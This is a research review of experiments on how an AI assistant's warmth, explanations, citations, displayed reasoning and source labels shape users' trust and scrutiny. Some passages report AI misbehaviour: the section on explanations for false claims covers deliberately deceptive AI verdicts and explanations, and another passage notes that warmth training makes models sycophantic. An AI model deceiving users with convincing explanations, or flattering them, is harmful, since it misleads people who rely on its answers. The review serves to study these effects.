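The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its manner varied in two ways. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. The personalized version said it would relate its explanations to the user's work, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from them. Some participants got both features and some got neither.

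The assistant that was neither warm nor personalized reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personalization alone made the reduction about 7 points smaller. The assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the one with neither (its reduction was 3.6 points smaller, p = .285). Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust.

They also had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, between 54 and 60 percent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Of those who had first rejected it, 9.5 percent switched to approving it. The assistant had a lot of influence even though it never explicitly recommended a decision. This is not evidence of careless reading, because participants had previously heard only the experts' side, and hearing the other side gave them some reason to reconsider. The budget decision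 also had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the added features might have backfired. Praise and personal references can look like attempts to persuade, and emojis can make a source seem less competent. The personalized answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words, which weren't about the budget, may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personalization were no longer statistically significant. This result is hard to interpret, because the features changed the length and readability. Both features made the answers easier to read, so easier text was not more persuasive in this experiment.

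The elaboration likelihood model offers another possible explanation. Personalizing a message by connecting it to someone's own life should make it more relevant to her and lead her to scrutinize it more closely. The assistant offered opinions without supporting facts, so closer scrutiny could have made its arguments less convincing. But this does not explain why personalization did no harm when the assistant was also warm, and it can't be tested without comparing strong and weak arguments. Yazan and colleagues suspect that personal references suited the warm assistant and clashed with the neutral one.

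### Why the experiments disagree

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The conversational Aida made small talk and also remembered what participants had said, so its closest counterpart in Harborview is the assistant that was both warm and personalized. That assistant was about as persuasive as the plain one, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, of roughly 10 points less persuasive to 3 points more. On this comparison, the Aida experiment found that a conversational manner increased trust, and the Harborview experiment found little or no benefit.

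The studies' different measures do not explain this well. Liao and Sundar asked how credible the information was and how much people trusted Aida, while the main results from Harborview concern confidence in the experts. But Yazan and colleagues also asked about trust in the assistant and found that its manner had no detectable effect.

The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. Aida answered a health question, and nobody contradicted the answer. The Harborview assistant argued against experts whose views participants had just read, and praise during an argument may come across as flattery. Participants there also had nothing at stake. Yazan and colleagues note that in their earlier work, warmth made people accept an assistant's answers mainly when they were uncertain, and a person with a worrying symptom may have more of that kind of uncertainty than one deciding an imaginary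 city's budget.

Small differences in manner may also matter. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to believe its false answers. Aida's small talk, by contrast, made people trust false claims more. A polite speaker may leave more room for disagreement than a friendly one, though that is a guess.

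Users' expectations could explain the most. If a conversational manner works by making an assistant seem less like a cold machine, it can help only where people expect a cold machine. Participants in Harborview rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale, and 80 percent of participants used chatbots at least weekly. They may already have had little of the negative machine heuristic for emojis to reduce. The less conversational Aida lacked the greetings and small talk that people are used to from ordinary assistants, and may have reminded them of an older kind of machine. If this explanation is right, the advantage that Liao and Sundar found should shrink as more people come to expect friendly assistants. Trust in false answers would not necessarily fall, because people might come to trust plain assistants as much as chatty ones.

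These experiments varied an assistant's manner while keeping its content much the same, which may be hard to do in practice. Yazan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Users of a warmer assistant may therefore have more errors to catch, even if its manner doesn't affect how closely they check.

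## Do explanations, citations and displayed reasoning prompt checking or replace it?

Unlike a friendly manner, an explanation or a citation gives users something to examine, but it can also reassure people who examine nothing.

Suppose the assistant in the power-bank example had linked its wrong answer to the airline's baggage page. If the traveller opens the page, she reads that power banks belong in the cabin, which is evidence against the answer. Otherwise, the link is an authority cue that makes the wrong answer look researched.

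Whether such a link does more good than harm depends on how many people open it. In an invented example, 60 percent of people follow a wrong answer that has no link. When the answer has a link, 70 percent of those who don't open it follow the answer, compared with 30 percent of those who do. If a quarter of people open the link, 60 percent still follow the answer overall (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60). If fewer do, the link causes more errors than it prevents.

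### Watching people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13.

Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

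Sources seemed more useful. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. In 11 cases over both rounds, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources. Having to think aloud probably made them more diligent, though. They checked sources in 64 percent of the cases where ChatGPT provided any, far more often than participants in the experiment that followed.

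### Explanations and links compared

In that preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The questions came from children's books of odd facts, and the researchers kept only those that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open them but were asked not to search the web themselves.

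| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the correct answers were surprising, which made the incorrect ones sound more plausible. Explanations made people follow both correct and incorrect answers more often, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links made people follow correct answers more often and incorrect ones less often, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002).

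Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answer. When they saw an explanation without links, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They may have read carelessly, but the explanations may also have been equally convincing, because ChatGPT had written them to support whichever answer it was asked to defend.

Follow-up questions may be a better sign of whether people felt a need to check. After a wrong answer with no explanation or links, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question. With an explanation, 28 percent did after both right and wrong answers, so explanations apparently satisfied people whether or not they were true. With links, 47 percent wrote one after a wrong answer and 34 percent after a right one.

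### Who opened the links

Participants opened at least one link in 22 to 28 percent of the answers that contained links, depending on the version. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

| | No links offered | Links offered, none opened | At least one link opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Followed wrong answers | 80.5% | 75.8% | 63.0% |

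People who ignored the links followed slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no links, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If unopened links worked as authority cues, they should have followed more. Self-selection is unlikely to hide a large cue effect, because the people who opened links were probably more suspicious, and removing them should leave a more trusting group. The links did make people more confident. After a wrong answer without an explanation, participants rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without.

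In the last column, people who opened a source still followed the wrong answer 63 percent of the time, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Clicks therefore overstate how much people checked, since they may have skimmed the page or opened one of the three sources that did not settle the question.

Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of links. When answers included links, people followed 68.2 percent of the wrong answers that had no explanation and 76.9 percent of those that had one. They also opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .086).

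### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can also expose an error. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. A reader willing to compare the two numbers can see the problem without outside knowledge.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People followed 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one (p = .002). So some people read the explanations closely enough to respond to their quality, but most still followed the answer when its explanation was contradictory.

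The contradictions arose naturally. Kim and colleagues did not write both a consistent and an inconsistent explanation for the same question, so people may have found those wrong answers less plausible for other reasons. Three questions is also a small sample.

### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Kim's links were all relevant, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested irrelevant ones in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each on any subject, and the answers came with no citation, one citation or five. Some participants got citations to pages from a relevant Google search, while others got random citations taken from the answers to other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could hover over a number to see the page's address.

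In a study by Ding and colleagues, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which still leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. The data hardly support the study's conclusion, which other researchers often repeat, that even random citations increase trust. Judging by the spread of the ratings, a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. The study's direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked, and they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 versus 7.73).

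It is also unclear how random citations lost so much of the gain. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent. For these checks to lower the average by 0.27 points, each one would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points, but the checked answers with random citations were rated only about 0.6 points below the average for answers with citations. The analysis treated all ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so some of the apparent loss may reflect chance differences between the groups. The same problem makes the overall benefit of citations less certain.

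People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This is evidence against the idea that each additional sign of research increases trust, as additional length may. People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but as with Aida's button, they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

None of this shows how people respond once they know a source doesn't support an answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with only six people, in which those who checked accepted 58 percent of answers with a matching source and 16 percent with an unrelated one.

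### Explanations for false claims

People can find a false verdict more persuasive when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI system then called each one true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the participants saw only this verdict, while the rest also saw a short explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

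For news headlines, deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by a little under half (0.32 and 0.72 points respectively), so most of the damage came from the verdicts.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, a comparison they did not preregister. If people's first ratings mostly leaned toward the correct answer, honest explanations had less room to change them, which could explain the difference. The paper also mislabels one of its example trivia items. It lists as true the statement that a plane's black box is black, and counts as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange.

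The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, true reasons would guarantee a correct verdict. One invalid explanation supported a headline that the television network Newsmax was planning to expand. Its reasons were that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager, which could both be true without any plan to expand.

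Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (β = −0.35, p = .02). They had no reliable effect on belief in true headlines that the system had called false (p = .13). This is slight evidence that people scrutinized the explanations. But there were only 28 headlines, about half of them false, and each had just one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations therefore accompanied different headlines, which may already have differed in plausibility.

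People who scored higher on a short version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were not reliably better at resisting the deceptive explanations, perhaps because they didn't know whether the reasons were true.

### Does visible reasoning make the system look superior?

Many assistants now display some of their chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model generates before its final answer, though companies often show users only a summary. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display encourages people to defer to the system. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment of their own.

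The argument is that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think, so users can conceive of it as an adviser. They become likely to defer to it when they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do, because being able to think doesn't by itself qualify someone to calculate a drug dose. The positive machine heuristic supplies some of that confidence.

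Lack and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of authority. On a strict version of that account, an expert's word replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh. They cite a study in which clinicians saw AI explanations that conflicted with medical facts, and some remarked that "the model must know something I don't". A user who thinks this way has noticed the flaw but taken it as a sign that the system knows more, so reading more closely would not protect them.

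If the argument is right, visible reasoning should make people accept more wrong answers, at least on problems too hard for them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly solved eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half of the solutions were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Different groups of 25 people saw different material.

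| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an explanation of why it was right | 74% | 58% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This seems more favorable than their conclusion that reasoning and explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group shown no reasoning or explanation (47.3 percent) and lower with the full reasoning (41.9 percent). It was slightly lower still with an explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

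Each cell of the table has only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than roughly 14 points could be chance. The experiment doesn't support the idea that visible reasoning makes people accept somewhat more wrong answers, but it can't rule it out. People who said they could not solve a problem, who were also the most likely to see the model as superior, judged the answer correctly 59 percent of the time with the full reasoning and 47 percent without it.

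Participants may have benefited from the reasoning without following it. They called it helpful in 57 percent of cases and accepted 87 percent of those answers. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent, and most of those answers were wrong. Muddled reasoning could be a cue that carries some information about accuracy, warning even people who can't find the mistake that an answer is unreliable. Companies that replace the raw reasoning with a tidy summary may remove that warning. However, people who already doubted an answer may have been more inclined to call its reasoning unhelpful.

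Some users also mistake an explanation for a record of how the model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people in Kim's think-aloud study took ChatGPT's explanations as more or less accurate accounts of this process, while three people who knew the technology well rejected that idea. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities that users can easily confuse: whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it helps them decide, and whether it reflects what the model did. An explanation that doesn't reflect what the model did may still contain a sound argument, which a user can check on its merits. But a user shouldn't accept an answer merely because the model appears to have gone through careful steps, since the explanation may not show the steps it took.

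### Evidence beside the answer

People check much more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click to open either of two documents the system had used, without leaving the window. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw neither.

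| Explanation | Opened every document | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

Explanations clearly replaced some checking here but did no measurable harm. The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they used right or wrong verdicts. This differs from Kim's result, probably because the explanations quoted or summarized the documents and so gave readers some of the evidence. Readers could also compare an explanation with its source in seconds, and some reported catching errors that way. Theta's explanations, by contrast, had no stated connection to its links.

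The setting encouraged diligence because Warren and colleagues asked participants after every claim which information they had used, listed the evidence as one of the options, and did not penalize them for choosing to do more research. The documents could also act as cues. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reputable.

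Ordinary users rarely click on the sources cited in AI-written search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. Google showed an AI-written summary on about 18 percent of their searches. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

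| Study | What looking required | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Leaving Google's results page | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a number | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a linked page | 26% of answers |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening a document in the same window | 64% of people opened every document |

Effort can't explain the whole pattern, because moving a mouse is easier than opening a page and people did it less. Moving the mouse revealed only an address, which is little help in judging whether an answer is right. What people could learn and why they were searching probably mattered too. Many Google searches are trivial, and someone who wants to know a film's running time has little reason to read the source.

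*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, proposes that sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete. This fits Kim's experiment well but underrates explanations in general. An explanation makes checking easier when it contains something the reader can compare with a document on the screen, her own knowledge or another sentence, as in the answer about Brazil. It mostly adds apparent authority when she has nothing to compare it with. A link makes checking easier only for people who might open it, and for everyone else it can only suggest that research took place.

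Making answers easier to check doesn't always change people's decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches the claims in an answer with evidence. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered trust in the model but did not detectably change how much they relied on it.

If people open links as rarely as Chapekis and colleagues observed, citations would do more good than harm only if they had almost no effect on people who don't open them. In the invented example, opening the link made people 30 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer. If 1 percent of people open it, that benefit disappears once the citation makes the other 99 percent about 0.3 points more likely to follow the wrong answer. None of these experiments was large enough to detect an effect that small.

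## Is it the adviser's label or its arguments that persuade?

Users often learn who or what is advising them before they read the advice. A label such as "AI", "medical doctor" or "trained on medical data" applies to everything the adviser writes, while a citation supports a single answer. In several large experiments, labels made little difference to how much a message persuaded people, and some researchers conclude that AI persuades through its arguments. But most of those experiments used only good arguments, which careless and careful readers accept alike, so they could easily miss it if a label made people check less carefully.

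### Bad arguments under five labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, so the experiment works much like an argument-quality test. One fallacious comment argued that people in Nepal should stick to their traditional fear of snakes because it had long saved lives.

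Different groups of participants read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A control group read nothing about the source. In fact, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance. Each article came with a fallacious comment for some participants and a sound one for others, so differences between the articles cannot explain the results.

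| Label | Rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8, with little difference between labels. They scored about 1.4 points higher than fallacious comments when there was no label, but only about half a point higher with the human label. Telling people that a human had written the comments thus reduced their sensitivity to bad logic by roughly two thirds. Ratings with the AI label were close to those in the control group, so the label did not make readers more skeptical.

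The human label may have made people think less, or people may have read carefully but judged a human's mistakes more leniently. Nahar and colleagues favor the first explanation because people who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished in 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else. The difference comes to six seconds per comment. But these averages are close to the median time for the whole session, so they probably include the instructions and the closing questionnaire. People may also have finished faster because they noticed fewer faults and so had less to puzzle over.

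The trust ratings fit Priester and Petty's finding that trusted sources get less scrutiny. But participants gave these ratings after reading the comments, and anyone who found them logical would probably trust the source more. Participants were about equally sure of their judgments under all four labels, so they would not have known from their confidence that they were missing more fallacies.

A few words about the author changed the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Most other experiments with labels have found much smaller effects, so it would be worth repeating this one before relying on the exact figures.

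Applying them directly to advice would also be risky, because participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and had no decision to make. The word "human" didn't indicate how competent the commenter was, whereas someone who asks an assistant for help has chosen a machine, perhaps because she thinks it knows more than she does.

The mixed labels may be more informative for companies that present an assistant as backed by named experts. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas refined by people. Only the first label made them more lenient. If users interpret "AI answers, reviewed by our doctors" in the second way, the mention of doctors may reassure them less than the company hopes. However, doctors have an authority that an unnamed human lacks, and Nahar and colleagues did not test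 professional titles.

### Labels on good arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the message raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

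The labels hardly changed how much the message raised support. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more), and about the same with the AI label as with no label. When the researchers excluded people who did not believe the label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.8 points but was still not statistically significant (p = .063). Labels also had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-generated content, and these results suggest that such labels will do little to make good messages less persuasive.

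Labels made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but that result tells us almost nothing about scrutiny. GPT-4o wrote evidence-based policy messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors, so readers had few mistakes to catch. The messages also used expert endorsement, so even people who saw no label received an authority cue. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, labels made no difference to how people judged sound comments, but they did affect judgments of comments containing fallacies. If those researchers had tested only sound comments, they would have concluded that labels don't matter.

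Unlabeled text is no longer a neutral baseline. Only 39 percent of people who saw no label thought a human had written the policy message, while 31 percent thought an AI had. Similar suspicions could explain why people judged unlabeled news comments much as they judged comments labeled "AI".

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an adviser's label affects how persuasive it is in conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief using facts and evidence. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others read that they were talking to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote like a human.

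Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the labels nor the writing styles made a reliable difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that people were persuaded by the model's facts and evidence, and that a human expert who could assemble the same facts would be just as persuasive.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two labels are a poor test of whether authority matters, because "AI" and "expert" both suggest competence. If they are about equally persuasive, swapping them will have no effect, however much people rely on them. A label such as "another participant in this study" would have been a better contrast. The deception also only partly worked. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent wrote comments that clearly treated the expert as human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.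 Since the model argued for well-supported conclusions, the experiment also has the same limitation as the one on policy messages.

### When a label does change minds

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. The 554 participants had negative attitudes toward the vaccine. Some debated with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was labeled either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

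Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 points with the human label. The three human identities worked about equally well, and none of them suggests medical knowledge, so greater apparent expertise probably doesn't explain the larger drop. Participants saw the human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they rated neutrality after the debate, so being persuaded may have led them to see their partner as more neutral.

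The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. The excluded people may have been harder to persuade. If they had changed their minds as much as people given the AI label did, the average drop under the human label would have been about 11 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been about 8.7 points, too close to the 7.1 points under the AI label to rule out chance. The exclusions could therefore account for much of the human label's advantage, but probably not all of it.

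Ballot and colleagues came closer than most to measuring scrutiny. They asked participants whether they had looked for flaws in the replies and thought of objections. Participants who saw the AI label reported doing this slightly more, but the difference was not significant (p = .06). The label had a clearer effect on what participants believed than on how hard they said they had looked for faults.

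Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results of the two experiments on conspiracy theories may differ because people are warier of AI on health topics and because attitudes toward chatbots have soured since the earlier study. The difference in labels may also explain the results, since a student or trainee may seem less intent on winning an argument than an "expert" does.

A damaging label can change how people engage with an assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. In a stronger version of this message, they also saw a picture of the head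 of OpenAI with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

The stronger warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). People who saw it also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, as judged by a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. If they had just dismissed what ChatGPT told them because of the warning, they would probably have written less. Attacking the source can therefore make people think more about a conversation.

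Arguing back more doesn't necessarily make people better judges. Petty and Cacioppo would probably call this biased scrutiny, since the warning gave people a partisan reason to look for objections. ChatGPT also defended the experts' view on every topic, so the extra arguing mostly helped people keep a mistaken belief. Testing whether suspicion also helps people catch errors would have required ChatGPT to be wrong some of the time.

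### Expert titles on health and financial advice

*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary AI with one presented as a specialist, which the experiments described so far did not do. In the study, 199 people in the United Kingdom read dialogues in which one person shows another a post that recommends something, such as an invented stomach drug called Celunova. GPT-4 wrote every post, but each was labelled as coming from an AI, an AI "explicitly trained on medical data", an average UK citizen or a medical doctor. The researchers changed the specialist labels to suit the subject in the finance and politics dialogues.

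Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the person in the dialogue was to follow the advice.

| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |
| Specialist AI | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Average citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| Human expert | 77 | 69 | 73 |

For health advice, the "average citizen" label scored reliably higher than the "specialist AI" label. Calling an AI a specialist brought no significant benefit in any of the three subjects. Calling a person a doctor rather than an average citizen brought no significant benefit either, though a medical degree presumably carries some weight. With about 50 people per label, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of less than roughly 14 points. The specialist AI scored slightly higher than the plain AI in all three subjects, so the title may have a small effect that this experiment could not establish.

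Participants also predicted what somebody else would do, but a person may think that others distrust AI and still follow its advice herself. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a similar gap. In one experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. In another, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. So a model's text can persuade people without any label, though legal advice can persuade because it is well written as much as because it is correct.

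Teigen and colleagues also varied the kind of argument, much as the 1981 exam study did. Half of the posts gave statistics, and half told a story about one person, like a teacher whose stomach trouble disappeared. A pilot group had rated the statistical arguments as stronger. If the specialist AI label made people less careful, statistics should have had less of an advantage under it. In health and finance, the labels made no reliable difference to that advantage. In politics, statistics scored 27 points higher than stories under the specialist AI label, with no significant difference under the other labels. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the label discouraged thought, but it is one result out of three, with about 25 people for each combination of label and argument, so it could well be chance.

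### "Edited by ChatGPT"

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen ran a fuller version of this test with office emails. In each of four exchanges, an employee asked a colleague for advice. The colleague was either both knowledgeable and helpful or neither, and supported the advice with either evidence or only personal opinion. The analysis covered 232 participants, half of whom saw the words "Edited by ChatGPT" at the end of every email. Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated how likely the employee was to follow the advice.

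Strong arguments raised the estimate by 18.7 points more than weak ones, and reliable colleagues raised it by 20.9 points more than unreliable ones. The ChatGPT label lowered the estimate by 7.2 points but did not detectably change the advantage of strong arguments (p = .50) or of reliable colleagues (p = .91). The label therefore worked as a cue that made all advice somewhat less convincing, and people distinguished good arguments from bad ones as well with the label as without it.

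Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared these judgments with a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a piece of advice should change someone's belief. The model starts with the odds that the advice is right and multiplies them by the chance of receiving this advice if it is right, divided by the chance of receiving it if it is wrong. In the invented example below, the reader starts at even odds (50 percent).

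| Sender and argument | Ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, strong argument | 9 | 90% |
| Unreliable, strong argument | 1.5 | 60% |
| Reliable, weak argument | 1.5 | 60% |
| Unreliable, weak argument | 0.67 | 40% |

In the last row, the advice makes the reader more doubtful, because an unreliable person who can offer only a weak argument gives reason to suspect the opposite. A strong argument raises belief 30 points more than a weak one when the sender is reliable (90 − 60), and 20 points more when the sender is unreliable (60 − 40). This makes sense because a statistic is better evidence when it comes from someone who can be trusted to report it correctly. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found that sender and argument reinforced each other in this way (p = .006). A trustworthy source seems to have made the quality of the argument matter more, whereas the human label on news comments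 made it matter less.

The model's predictions accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in people's beliefs, with or without the ChatGPT label. Predictions and beliefs therefore rose and fell together, but this doesn't establish how people reached their judgments. Someone could match the pattern closely by combining quick impressions of the sender and the argument.

The design may also have made people more discerning than usual. Each participant saw reliable and unreliable colleagues and strong and weak arguments, one after another, which made the contrasts easy to notice. Like the participants who read about Celunova, they were predicting someone else's decision. "Edited by ChatGPT" is also a weaker label than "written by AI", because the colleague remains responsible for the advice.

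### Does conversation make people weigh arguments?

If advisers persuade mainly through their arguments, getting people to think more about those arguments might change how persuasive they are. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways. Some participants read a single general message, and others read one tailored to their background. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions to help people persuade themselves to change position.

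Neither kind of conversation persuaded people significantly more than the single general message, although the researchers had expected conversation to increase elaboration and therefore persuasion. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points out of 100. Where the four methods worked, they moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision, and that the quality of a message's content matters more. They also caution that chatting is only one way to make people think.

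This is a weaker challenge to the elaboration likelihood model than it seems, because the model predicts that more thought makes only strong arguments more persuasive. People who think hard about an argument against their own position may also come up with more objections, so extra resistance in some people could cancel out extra persuasion in others. The researchers kept the main arguments similar across the groups and did not compare strong arguments with weak ones. They also report no measure of how much people thought, so the conversations may not have increased scrutiny.

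The results of the motivational interview give some support to the idea that content matters. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments during the interview, which tended to be the least persuasive method and had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

### Are many facts an argument or a cue?

The largest study of AI persuasion offers more specific evidence that content matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

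Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that produced more checkable claims per conversation tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average.

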